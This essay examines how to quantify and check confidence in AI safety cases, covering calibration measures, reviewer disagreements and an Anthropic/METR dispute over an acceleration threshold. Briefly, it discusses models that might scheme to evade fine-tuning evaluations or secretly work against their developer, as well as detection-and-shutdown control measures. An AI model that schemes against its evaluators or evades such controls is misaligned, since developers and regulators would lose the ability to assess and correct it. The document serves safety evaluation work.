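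A second argument can reduce the risk that comes from a flaw in the first. If each has a 1% chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 0.01%, and the one-in-ten-thousand risk above falls to about two in a million. Physicists used this approach to assess the danger from black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any black hole would evaporate, that a stable one would probably keep its electric charge and so be harmless, and that if both of those arguments failed, the survival of dense stars ruled out the dangerous cases. Two arguments about an AI system that both rely on the same red team would reduce the risk much less, for the same reason that three safeguards with a common weakness do.

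### Methods for combining confidence

Real safety cases have hundreds of claims, and engineers have proposed formal methods for combining the confidence in them. Bayesian networks assign each claim a probability that depends on the claims below it. Dempster–Shafer theory distinguishes evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. In their NASA report *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016; journal version 2017), Graydon and Holloway reviewed a dozen proposals and found little evidence that any of them would give safety engineers trustworthy results. The proponents had mostly offered an illustrative example with a plausible answer rather than experiments or studies of past cases. Graydon and Holloway also constructed counterexamples in which the methods gave implausible answers.

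Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, describe a Bayesian method in which the user decides how far belief in a conclusion should fall if one supporting claim is false. They suppose that a software tool might save effort by spreading the weight evenly across the supporting claims by default. For a system with ten deadly hazards, nine under control and one known to be out of control, that default would leave 90% belief that the system is safe, when the right answer is close to zero. A reviewer can check for this error by setting one essential claim to false and seeing whether confidence in the conclusion drops to near zero.

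Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in safety-critical software, take a stricter approach called Assurance 2.0. The developer has to make the argument logically valid, support its lowest-level claims with strong evidence, and answer critics' objections before it makes sense to calculate confidence. The developer can then multiply the confidences if the claims are independent, or otherwise add up the doubts, which gives the lower limit derived above (*Assurance 2.0*, 2020). The paper also allows verbal ratings but suggests that the "product" of 15 to 25 "high" ratings should be only "medium". If "high" means 97%, the probability that twenty independent claims are all true is only 54%.

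Bloomfield and Rushby expect Assurance 2.0 to escape the counterexamples because it applies numbers only to arguments that have passed the logical checks, and because its methods are conservative. This is reasonable, but conservative methods don't ensure that their inputs are accurate.

The time required is another concern. Diemert and Weber estimate the work for a safety case with about 350 claims and pieces of evidence, roughly the average size of six published examples. With sensible default settings, a user would make between 390 and 735 decisions, depending on the method, and need 13 to 26 hours. Without defaults, the most flexible of the three methods they consider would require more than 10,000 decisions. These figures come from a model rather than from measurements, and Diemert and Weber assume that judging a piece of evidence takes five minutes. A red-team report could easily take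 a day. If each of the 132 pieces of evidence took even an hour, the shortest estimate would rise from 13 hours to about 134.

Suppose the method is affordable and produces a combined confidence of 90%. It still isn't obvious what the number means. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, use a system called subjective logic, which splits each opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. If *r* is the amount of evidence for a claim and *s* the amount against it, then

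belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2).

Say a filter has stopped all 8 test attacks, giving a belief of 80% and an uncertainty of 20%. Splitting the uncertainty evenly between belief and disbelief gives an overall estimate of 90%. If the filter had stopped 89 attacks out of 98, the estimate would also be 90%, but with an uncertainty of only 2%. The next few tests could easily change the first estimate but would hardly affect the second, and reporting only the 90% hides that difference.

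Herd and colleagues also want developers to justify every step from evidence to conclusion by giving one opinion about the conclusion if the premise is true and another if it is false. They treat two opinions as independent only if they rest on separate bodies of evidence. If a report on 8 successful tests leaves 20% uncertainty, a second report on 8 different successful tests would cut it to 11%, but a second report on the same tests should leave it at 20%. These distinctions are useful to a reviewer, but Herd and colleagues support their method with a worked example, the kind of support that Graydon and Holloway found inadequate.

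### A cyber-misuse argument in numbers

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. It starts from a published template and expands the part about new kinds of attack. Nobody can test for these in advance, so the template relies on the claim that the company can detect a new kind of attack and take the system offline within seven days. This allows one day for monitoring to detect the attack, five for staff to revise the safety case, and one for the company to shut the system down.

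Each of these three claims needs evidence and a side-claim that the evidence is relevant. For example, a successful shutdown drill is good evidence only if managers would also follow the procedure under commercial pressure. A final side-claim is that there are no delays between the stages. Barrett and colleagues assigned invented probabilities to these seven elements.

| Stage | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product |
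|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within 1 day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Revision within 5 days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Shutdown within 1 day | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| No delays between stages | – | 80% | 80% |

Multiplying the confidences in the last column gives a combined confidence of 17%. The doubts add up to 150%, so the lower limit is zero. Barrett and colleagues state that this limit assumes independence, but it holds without that assumption. They don't calculate the upper limit, which is the confidence in the weakest element, 60%. Even these modest-looking doubts therefore leave the combined confidence anywhere between 0% and 60%.

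For overall confidence to reach 95%, each of the seven elements would need about 99.3% under either method, and these elements are only a small fragment of a full safety case. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such figures for claims about future events. They also doubt that the elements are independent, since the same team and budget might support all three stages.

Both methods also give developers an incentive to leave out assumptions, because each uncertain claim they add lowers the overall figure. Assurance 2.0 permits manual adjustments to compensate, but these are subjective. It is safer to compare figures only between versions of an argument that rest on the same claims. In the example, answering the doubt about detection would raise the confidence from 17% to 25%, while answering the doubt about shutdown would raise it to 20%. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend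 this sort of comparison over relying on the absolute figure, and Barrett and colleagues agree.

To supply the probabilities, Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own. Their experts were 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, playing 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. The copies answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if their estimates came close together. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to copies whose answers stayed stable.

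As a test, the panel forecast 100 events whose outcomes were decided after the model's training data ended. Its probabilities were better calibrated than those from the forecasting site Metaculus, but also less extreme. This is encouraging but limited evidence. Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful forecasts, as the 3.1% example in the first section shows.

Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight doubts listed in the cyber template. The panel gave seven of them a 62% to 73% chance each of being justified, including the worries that serious attacks might stay undisclosed and that developers have an incentive not to shut systems down. It gave a 19% chance to the eighth, that models might scheme to get around the fine-tuning used to test them. If the eight doubts were independent, the chance that none was justified would be about 0.03%. If they were not, it could be as high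 as 27%. These figures apply to an unfinished safety case, and Barrett and colleagues expect further work on it to resolve most of the doubts.

Over ten runs, each estimate varied by only about 4 to 7 percentage points. Barrett and colleagues consider this consistency a strength of the method, and it does help an outside reviewer reproduce a figure. But 50 copies of one model share the same training data and probably many of the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 50 separately trained experts. Nobody can check the 62% to 73% as they could the panel's news forecasts, because there is no record of how often such doubts turn out to be justified. Barrett and colleagues suggest mixed panels of people and models, and for now expect human experts to remain involved.

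In a 2024 interview study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 safety practitioners had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view.

### Evidence that counts twice

A developer can also become too confident in a single claim by counting similar tests as separate evidence. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly working against its developer. Part of the evidence was that the model did badly on eleven tests of situational awareness, roughly its knowledge of its own circumstances and its ability to use that knowledge. The reviewers found that nine of the eleven were variations on one problem, in which the model has to realize that finishing a task requires changing a configuration file.

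Suppose a model without the dangerous ability is twice as likely to fail any given test as a model that has it. If the odds start even, eleven independent failures would raise the odds that the model lacks the ability to 2¹¹ to 1, or 2,048 to 1, which is a confidence of 99.95%. If the nine similar tests count as one, there are only three separate pieces of evidence, and the odds would rise to 8 to 1, a confidence of 89%.

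The reviewers gave no such figures. They considered the necessary inputs too subjective and the pieces of evidence too interdependent, and their main worry was whether the tests resembled real use at all. They concluded that the tests moderately supported the narrow claim that the model doesn't reliably show the tested behaviors, but only weakly supported the broader claim that it lacks the situational awareness that would matter in real use. For example, a model might fail such tests because it is bad at using tools, or might gradually pick up the relevant knowledge over many sessions. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence this way found it a useful discipline, though the results were "not directly useful".

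A reviewer should also ask how much a test changed the developer's confidence in a claim. If the developer was 90% confident before testing and 92% confident afterwards, most of that confidence came from something other than the test, and the developer should explain its source in the safety case.

### What a sound derivation leaves unproved

A derivation can be sound and still leave out the hazard that matters. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of aviation, where engineers have become very good at verifying that a system meets its safety requirements. No accident involving a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure of that verification. The accidents came from requirements that didn't deal with all the hazards, as in the 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not properly allowed for a fault in a single sensor. A complete list of hazards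 is much harder to write for a general-purpose AI model because it has so many possible uses.

The people who approve a system may also not understand the argument for it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that a safety case is no longer good evidence that they do, because companies are in a hurry and AI can write a coherent case that nobody has thought through. They propose that decision-makers document what they understand and take tests on it. They have designed the tests but not yet tried them on anyone.

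The input probabilities can be wrong even when the list of hazards is complete and the reader is careful. As in the first section, two developers with the same evidence about the coding assistant could state 1.25% and 2% because one trusts the red team more. Each may have done the arithmetic correctly, allowed for attacks that beat both safeguards, and explained their reasons. A reviewer may find one set of reasons more persuasive, but can't tell from the derivations which developer's probabilities would match the failure rate over many such systems.

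## Calibration limited to cases where the decision would change

Only outcomes can show which of two developers judged a red team correctly. But a regulator doesn't need every stated probability to match the outcomes, because the largest errors are often harmless.

Suppose developers submit two sets of 1,000 safety cases to the first section's regulator, which restricts a system if the stated probability of failure is above 2%. A restriction still causes a loss of 2 units, and a failure of an unrestricted system causes a loss of 100. We assume for now that the observed failure rates are the true ones.

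| Set | Stated probability | Cases | Observed rate | Regulator's decision | Cheaper decision | Avoidable cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 500 | 3% | Leave unrestricted | Restrict | 500 |
| A | 5% | 500 | 3% | Restrict | Restrict | 0 |
| B | 0.1% | 500 | 1% | Leave unrestricted | Leave unrestricted | 0 |
| B | 20% | 500 | 5% | Restrict | Restrict | 0 |

The developers in Set A predicted 30 failures and 30 happened, so their average was right. Yet the regulator wrongly left 500 systems unrestricted, at an average loss of 3 units each, when restricting them would have meant a loss of 2 units each. In Set B the developers predicted about 100 failures and only 30 happened. Their low estimates were a tenth of the true rate and their high ones were four times the true rate, but perfect estimates would not have changed any decision.

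The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, the average gap between the stated probability and the observed rate. It is 2 percentage points for Set A and about 8 for Set B, so it ranks Set A as better, although Set B is better for this regulator.

Decision-restricted calibration requires accuracy only where an error would change the decision. In the simplest version, a reviewer groups cases by stated probability and checks that each group's observed rate is on the same side of the decision threshold as its stated probability. Set B passes, and half of Set A fails. Real developers won't give 500 systems exactly the same probability, so a reviewer has to choose a way to pool cases.

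### Sides, bands and disagreements

The reviewer could pool all the cases on each side of the threshold and check whether the number of failures on that side equals the sum of the stated probabilities. Set B fails this test on both sides, even though the regulator made the right choices. The developers predicted 0.5 failures among the unrestricted systems and 5 happened, and they predicted 100 among the restricted ones and 25 happened. The regulator therefore expected 50 units of harm from the unrestricted systems and got 500, which matters if it has to plan for emergencies.

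Pooling can also hide wrong decisions. Suppose 400 systems with a stated probability of 0.5% never fail, while 100 systems with a stated probability of 2% fail 4% of the time. The developers predicted 2 + 2 = 4 failures on this side of the threshold and 4 happened, so the pooled figures match. But the regulator would have saved 200 units by restricting the 100 riskier systems.

The reviewer could instead check only a band around the threshold, such as cases with stated probabilities from 1% to 4%. This works if no stated probability is wrong by more than a factor of two. A system at 0.9% then fails at most 1.8% of the time and one at 4.5% fails at least 2.25% of the time, so errors outside the band can't change a decision. Without that limit on the error, the band leaves out the mistakes that cause the largest losses. If systems with a stated probability of 0.1% really fail 10% of the time,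 each one causes a loss 8 units larger than a restriction would, and the reviewer never looks at them. The band catches the problem in Set A only because the developers wrote 1%, and it would have contained no cases if they had written 0.9%.

The narrowest check compares the developer's probabilities with a reviewer's. It covers only the pivotal cases, in which the two probabilities fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and the outcomes show whose advice would have led to smaller losses. It can't find errors that the developer and reviewer share. If a reviewer had also given 1% to the first 500 systems in Set A, there would have been no pivotal cases, and the regulator would have lost the same 500 units without any warning.

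### Decision calibration

The formal version of pooling by decision comes from machine learning. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) considers a company that sells predictions to many hospitals, such as the chances that a skin lesion is one of several diseases. The hospitals have different treatments and costs, and the company doesn't know them. Full calibration would let every hospital act as if the predictions were correct, but with many possible diseases it needs far too much data. The paper therefore requires only that the predictions be good enough for a stated set of decisions.

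Let *p* be the stated probability and *y* the outcome, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Let *d*(*p*) be the regulator's decision when it sees *p*. Now imagine a second outcome, *ŷ*, that equals 1 with a probability of exactly *p*. Decision calibration requires that

average of cost(*ŷ*, *d*(*p*)) = average of cost(*y*, *d*(*p*))

for every cost function and decision rule in a set chosen beforehand. The left side is the cost that the regulator would expect if it took the stated probabilities at face value. The right side is the cost it actually bears.

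For our regulator, a restricted system brings a loss of 2 units whether or not it fails, so the two sides of the equation can differ only over the unrestricted systems. They are equal when the number of failures among those systems equals the sum of their stated probabilities. If the regulator keeps its 2% rule but its losses might change, for example because failures of restricted systems also do some harm, the sum of the stated probabilities has to match the number of failures both above and below the threshold. With any number of options, a reviewer groups the cases by the option that the decision-maker would choose and compares the average prediction with the average outcome in each group.

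This kind of calibration lets a regulator predict its losses. It also ensures that the regulator can't reduce them by reversing all its decisions on one side of the threshold, because the average failure rate is at most 2% among the unrestricted systems and above 2% among the restricted ones. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) call these guarantees "no surprises" and "no regrets" in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*. Set B provides the second guarantee, but a regulator relying on it would predict its losses badly.

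Zhao and colleagues tested the idea on images of skin lesions with seven possible diagnoses, using a neural network with an accuracy of around 90%. In their example, a hospital decides whether to treat a patient. Before they adjusted the network's probabilities, the hospital's real losses were generally much greater than those calculated from the probabilities. Afterwards the two nearly matched. They also tried 500 randomly generated loss functions with three options each. The gap between expected and real losses shrank there as well, but real losses fell only slightly, so the adjustment mostly improved the predictions of losses rather than the decisions. Image collections also supply thousands of labelled examples, far more than the number of outcomes available to any regulator of frontier AI.

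### The loss from one decision and from the worst decision

An error in a stated probability matters to the regulator only through its cost. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, measure that cost directly. They compare what a decision-maker gets by acting on the stated probabilities with what it would have got by replacing each one with the observed rate for its group. For one fixed decision, they call the average difference the calibration fixed decision loss. For the 2% regulator, a group of *n* cases with an observed rate *r* adds

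100 × *n* × |*r* − 0.02|

to the total if *r* and the stated probability are on opposite sides of the threshold, and nothing otherwise. Set A has a total loss of 100 × 500 × 0.01 = 500 units, or half a unit per case, and Set B has none.

Hu and Wu give a similar example with umbrellas. A forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain on half of the days and 60% on the other half, but it rains on 20% of the days with a 40% forecast and 80% of the days with a 60% forecast. The expected calibration error is 20 percentage points. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50% loses nothing, because the correct probabilities would lead to the same choice every day. But someone who hates getting wet and takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 40% would also carry it on all the days when the actual chance of rain is 20%. If we scale that person's payoffs so that the best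 and worst results differ by 1, the average loss is about 0.17 per day.

The calibration decision loss is the largest such loss over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1, so it limits the loss even for people whose costs the forecaster doesn't know. Hu and Wu show that it is at most twice the expected calibration error (as a fraction) and at least the square of that error. Our regulator's costs fit this scale if we divide them by 100. Converted back to the original units, the upper limit for Set A is 4 units per case, while the actual loss is half a unit. For Set B, the limit is about 16 units and the actual loss is zero. A small calibration error therefore guarantees a small loss for every decision-maker, but a large one doesn't show that any particular regulator lost money.

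Their analysis also shows that a band around the threshold is good enough if the errors are known to be small everywhere, which is the same assumption that the 1% to 4% band needed. Suppose 10,000 forecasts are spread evenly over 100 different probabilities, each wrong by 10 percentage points, and the decision changes at 50%. Only about a fifth of the forecasts are close enough to the threshold for the error to change the decision, and the average loss is at most about 0.04. With 100 million forecasts spread over 10,000 probabilities, each wrong by 1 point, the calibration error falls tenfold, but the limit on the loss falls a hundredfold, to 0.0004, because the errors are smaller and fewer forecasts are close enough to the threshold for an error to matter.

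### Every threshold at once

A decision with two options and one threshold has a V-shaped loss, whose graph is two straight lines that meet at the threshold. Gopalan and colleagues state that V-shaped losses form a basis for every bounded loss under which honest forecasts do best, so a complicated decision is equivalent to a weighted mixture of threshold decisions. Hu and Wu use this to show that the largest loss at any single threshold is at least half of the calibration decision loss. A reviewer who wants to protect every possible user can therefore check thresholds alone and underestimate the worst loss by at most a factor of two.

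If a set of stated probabilities causes no loss at any threshold, it is calibrated in the ordinary sense, meaning that the stated and observed failure rates are equal in every group. Suppose a group with a stated probability of 0.1% fails 1% of the time, as in Set B. A regulator with a threshold of 0.5% would leave those systems unrestricted when it should restrict them. Whenever a group's two rates differ, a regulator whose threshold lies between them will make the wrong decision about that group.

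Requiring calibration on each side of every threshold also means requiring it at every stated probability, which can be shown by subtraction. In the calibration table in the first section, developers predicted 4 failures among the systems at 1% or below, and 4 happened. They predicted 10 among the systems at 2% or below, and 16 happened. Subtracting gives the figures for the systems at exactly 2%, which are 6 predicted and 12 observed. If the totals had matched at every cutoff, every row would have matched too.

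This argument requires a yes-or-no outcome, so that each forecast is a single number and one threshold can separate any two forecasts. If a developer forecast the chances of no incident, a minor one and a catastrophe, each forecast would be a list of numbers. Full calibration would then require checking every list the developer might state, and Zhao and colleagues note that the data needed can grow exponentially with the number of possible outcomes. Limiting the check to decision-makers with a modest number of options keeps it feasible.

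V-calibration is a weaker requirement built from the same V-shaped losses. It compares the loss from following the forecasts with the loss from the best *constant* decision, here either always restricting or never restricting. In Set A, following the developers' forecasts gives a loss of 2,500 units and restricting every system gives a loss of 2,000, so the developers fail by 500. In Set B, following their forecasts gives a loss of 1,500 units, and they pass easily. The related idea of U-calibration covers every bounded decision instead of only those with one threshold.

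A forecaster can pass V-calibration at every threshold and still be miscalibrated in the ordinary sense. Hu and Wu give an example in which the forecaster says 25% on half of the days and 75% on the other half. It never rains on the 25% days and always rains on the 75% days. No constant decision beats these forecasts at any threshold, even though each is off by 25 percentage points. For a regulator, V-calibration is a basic test of whether the safety cases are better than no safety cases, and developers can pass it while still causing avoidable losses.

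Checking every decision at once is also difficult in practice. If each developer states a slightly different number, such as 1.03% or 1.04%, grouping cases by stated probability leaves one case in each group, with an observed rate of either 0% or 100%. Gopalan and colleagues prove that no finite number of independent cases is enough to estimate the calibration decision loss if the comparison allows any correction to the stated probabilities. Estimating it becomes manageable if corrections must preserve the order of the forecasts, so that a system with a higher stated probability never ends up with a lower corrected one.

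When a decision depends on a single threshold, a correction that preserves the order of the probabilities only moves the cutoff. For the 1,000 systems in the earlier calibration table, a regulator who trusts the stated probabilities restricts every system above 2% and incurs a total loss of 2,200 units. Restricting every system above 1% would have reduced the loss to 1,600. The difference of 600 units is exactly the loss from the systems in the 2% row. Gopalan and colleagues also show that these corrections can't help any decision-maker much if the stated probabilities are nearly calibrated, on average, over every interval. The pooled checks on each side of the threshold and the check on a band all use such intervals.

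### Small errors that flip decisions

Some measures of calibration deliberately ignore tiny differences between forecasts. This is appealing because nobody could defend the difference between a 1.99% and a 2.01% chance of failure, but a regulator with a 2% threshold would accept the first and reject the second.

*Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) gives an extreme example. A forecaster gives a 50.01% chance of rain on half of the days, and it rains on none of them. On the other days the forecaster gives 49.99%, and it always rains. These forecasts are only 0.01 percentage points away from perfect calibration, since a forecast of 50% every day would have been perfectly calibrated. Yet someone who takes an umbrella only when the forecast is above 50% makes the wrong choice every day.

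The same thing can happen at 2%. Suppose 500 systems with a stated probability of 1.99% fail 4% of the time, and 500 with a stated probability of 2.01% never fail. The regulator leaves the dangerous systems alone and restricts the safe ones, at a total cost of 3,000 units. The right decisions would have cost 1,000, and restricting all or none of the systems would have cost 2,000. A smooth measure doesn't detect this because it must give nearly equal weight to errors at nearly equal probabilities, so the underestimate at 1.99% cancels the overestimate at 2.01%.

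Hartline and colleagues propose a remedy, which is to add random noise to the forecasts. With enough noise, the regulator would restrict about half of each group, reducing the expected cost in this example to 2,000 units. They prove that if forecasts are within a small distance ε of perfect calibration, adding suitable noise limits any decision-maker's loss to roughly √ε, and that no method of adjusting the forecasts can guarantee much better. The result is useful mathematically, but a regulator could hardly tell a company that its product had been restricted at random. It would be easier to treat forecasts close to the threshold as ties and ask for more evidence.

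### When the developer and the reviewer disagree

A reviewer's opinion is worth money to the regulator only if it changes a decision. Take the pivotal cases in which the developer's probability is at most 2% and the reviewer's is above it. If the regulator follows the developer, it leaves the system unrestricted and pays 100*y*, where *y* is again 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If it follows the reviewer, it pays 2. Over all of these cases,

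cost of following the developer − cost of following the reviewer = Σ(100*y* − 2) = 100 × Σ(*y* − 0.02).

With 100 pivotal cases and 5 failures, following the reviewer's advice saves 100 × (5 − 2) = 300 units. With 1 failure, it loses 100 units. Following the advice is better exactly when more than 2% of these systems fail.

The stated probabilities determine which cases are pivotal but don't appear in the formula, so in a pivotal case it makes no difference whether the developer said 0.1% or 1.9%, or whether the reviewer said 3% or 30%. The other cases drop out because the regulator would make the same decision, and incur the same loss, on either party's advice. More generally, if a failure causes a loss of *L* and the threshold is *t*, the difference is *L* × Σ(*y* − *t*).

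When the developer would restrict a system and the reviewer would not, the same formula applies with the sign reversed, so the reviewer does better if fewer than 2% of these cases end in failure. The regulator would learn very little from a combined failure rate for both types of disagreement. The derivation also requires an outcome for every pivotal case, so it relies on the first section's assumption that a failure of a restricted system is still recorded.

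A developer can be perfectly calibrated overall and still lose this comparison. Suppose a developer gives 400 systems a 1% probability of failure, and about 1% of them do fail. The reviewer agrees with the developer on 360 of them but gives the other 40 a probability above 2%. Those 40 fail 7% of the time, and the other 360 fail 0.33% of the time.

| | Cases | Failure rate | Expected failures | Cost if the regulator follows the developer | Cost if it follows the reviewer |
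|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the reviewer | 40 | 7% | 2.8 | 280 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 360 | 0.33% | 1.2 | 120 | 120 |
| Total | 400 | 1% | 4 | 400 | 200 |

The regulator halves its costs by following the reviewer, and the formula gives the same saving: 100 × 40 × (0.07 − 0.02) = 200 units. The calibration checks above would have found nothing wrong with the developer's numbers. The developer's 1% is correct for the 400 systems as a group, but the reviewer knows something that separates the dangerous ones from the rest. Zhao and colleagues warn that decision calibration does not guarantee anything about individual cases. Their definition covers only decision rules that depend on the prediction itself, and the reviewer's flag is additional information.

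Multicalibration is stronger than ordinary calibration because it requires the probabilities to be calibrated within many identifiable groups. If the developer's probabilities had to be calibrated separately for flagged and unflagged systems, they would have to be 7% for flagged systems and 0.33% for unflagged ones, and the disagreement would disappear.

The reviewer can win this comparison even if its calibration is terrible. If it had given all 40 flagged systems a 30% chance of failure, it would have predicted 12 failures when about 3 were likely, and the regulator would still have saved 200 units. An insurer would have good reason to complain about the 30%. But the comparison does penalize a reviewer that flags too many systems. If the reviewer had put all 400 systems above 2%, they would all have been pivotal, and following its advice would have cost 800 units instead of 400.

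The saving is also the most the review is worth. A saving of 200 units over 400 systems is half a unit per case, so a review that costs more than that per case isn't worth buying for this purpose alone. These figures are all long-run averages, and with only 40 real cases, a single failure would be enough to put the reviewer ahead.

### If the threshold moves

The analysis so far assumes that people agree on the 2% threshold. They may well not, since they could dispute either of the two losses used to calculate it. If the loss from a restriction is 2 units and the loss from a failure is between 50 and 200, the threshold could be from 1% to 4%.

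The reviewer can then require that the stated probabilities cause no loss at any threshold in that range. Groups with a stated probability between 1% and 4% have to be fully calibrated, because a possible threshold would lie in any gap between the stated and observed rates. Groups with a stated probability below 1% have to fail at most 1% of the time, and groups above 4% have to fail at least 4% of the time. This is safer than the simple band, which ignores everything outside it. Set B still passes. Both halves of Set A now fail the requirement, since a regulator with a threshold of 3.5% would wrongly restrict the systems with a stated probability of 5%.

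As the range of possible thresholds widens, the requirement approaches ordinary calibration. For ordinary failures, a range of 1% to 4% might be realistic. For catastrophes, the illustrative limits in the first section ran from 0.1% to one in ten million, and checking calibration over that range would save the reviewer almost no work. The regulator also has to set the range before the outcomes are known. Otherwise each party will argue for the threshold that makes its own record look best. A developer who knows the threshold in advance may also tune its numbers to it.

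### More options and other users

Real regulators can do more than restrict a system or leave it alone. Suppose our regulator can also order extra monitoring, which costs half a unit and prevents half of the harm. The expected cost of monitoring is 0.5 + 50*p*. This is lower than the expected cost of leaving the system unrestricted when *p* is above 1%, and lower than that of a full restriction when *p* is below 3%, so the regulator now has two thresholds instead of one.

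Adding monitoring as a third option makes some errors harmless and others harmful. Suppose a system has a stated probability of 1.5% and a true probability of 2.5%. With two options, the regulator wrongly leaves it unrestricted and loses half a unit. With three, monitoring is the best choice at either probability, so the error causes no loss. If the stated probability is instead 0.8% and the true one is 1.5%, the error is harmless with two options. With three, the regulator should order monitoring but doesn't, and loses a quarter of a unit. Adding options creates more points where an error can change the decision, but the regulator usually loses less at each because the neighboring options are more alike.

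A regulator who can adjust a setting continuously, such as a limit on the number of customers, would change it a little in response to almost any error. Hu and Wu show that under one standard way of scoring such choices, in which the loss grows with the square of the error, the loss from miscalibration equals the average squared gap between stated and observed rates. By that measure, Set B is about 28 times worse than Set A. The claim that Set B is harmless applies only to a regulator with a threshold between 1% and 5%.

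People other than the regulator will also use these estimates. An insurer that based its premiums on the stated 0.1% would collect 50 units from the first half of Set B and pay out 500. If failures are independent, a company planning to run ten of those systems on one network would calculate a 1% chance of at least one failure, when the true chance is 9.6%. The regulator might also have to rule on the whole network, and with a 2% threshold it would wrongly approve it.

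Given these objections, decision-restricted calibration works well for judging whether stated probabilities served a particular regulator, but it is a poor general measure of a developer's honesty or skill. A regulator could reasonably use it for its own decisions and still publish the full calibration table for everyone else.

### Anthropic, METR and a factor of two

A disagreement in November 2026 shows how a very small numerical difference can matter when it falls at a threshold. Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes its two conditions. Overall progress in capabilities must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase must plausibly be due to AI rather than to more computing power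 or other inputs.

Anthropic wrote in its public Risk Report in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speedup above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

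In its review, METR accepted the "low" risk rating but thought it "plausible" that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The values 1.97 and 2 are practically the same measurement, but the policy puts them on opposite sides of that threshold. A disagreement between 1.2 and 1.6 would have been much larger numerically, but no decision would have depended on it.

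This resembles a pivotal case, but the disputed quantity is a capability, not a probability of failure. No later event will settle it the way a break-in settles a claim about the coding assistant, so there is no *y* to put into the formula. Better data might improve the estimate of the acceleration, but people could still dispute how to measure it.

The two parties may also have been closer than their public conclusions suggest, since both thought it plausible that the factor was above two. Suppose Anthropic had put the probability of a factor above two at 40% and METR had put it at 55%. Their disagreement would determine whether the policy applied if it required a probability above 50%, but if it required only 20%, both would have to conclude that it applied.

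A longer study that METR published the same day shows how uncertain the measurement is. Brinsa reports that most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. One analysis, based on a composite of many benchmarks, gave a factor of 1.9. Other assumptions about task difficulty, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. The team subjectively estimated that roughly 80% of the increase was due to AI.

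The choice of baseline could also decide the matter. Anthropic's policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much, and METR noted that a slow stretch before late 2025 might exaggerate the later increase. If the fastest earlier rate was 10% higher than METR's baseline, a factor of 2 would fall to about 1.8.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, read its published version and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Outsiders have little hope of telling which view is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

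## How many cases a check needs when failures are rare

A reviewer can count how often a defined failure such as a break-in happens, though it may take a great many cases before the count means much. The dispute over Anthropic's speedup can't be settled by waiting for outcomes in this way. The figures below assume that the cases are independent, so that the outcome of one carries no information about another. Dependence usually makes a check weaker than these figures suggest.

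### The binomial test

Suppose developers have given each of 120 systems a 1% probability of failure. If they are right, the probability of exactly *k* failures is

C(120, *k*) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹²⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(120, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* systems fail. Replacing 1% with 5% gives the probabilities if the developers are badly wrong.

| Failures among 120 systems | Probability if the true rate is 1% | Probability if the true rate is 5% |
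|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.9% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 36.3% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 21.8% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| 4 or more | 3.3% | 85.6% |

The reviewer chooses a cutoff before the outcomes arrive. If the reviewer rejects the 1% estimate at four or more failures, there is a 3.3% chance of rejecting it when it is accurate and an 86% chance of rejecting it when the true rate is 5%. A cutoff of three would catch more errors, but it would also reject accurate estimates 12% of the time.

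The power drops quickly for smaller errors, to 49% if the true rate is 3% and 22% if it is 2%. A regulator with a 2% threshold ought to restrict systems that fail 3% of the time, but this check would miss that error about half the time. Passing it rules out only large errors in the 1% estimate.

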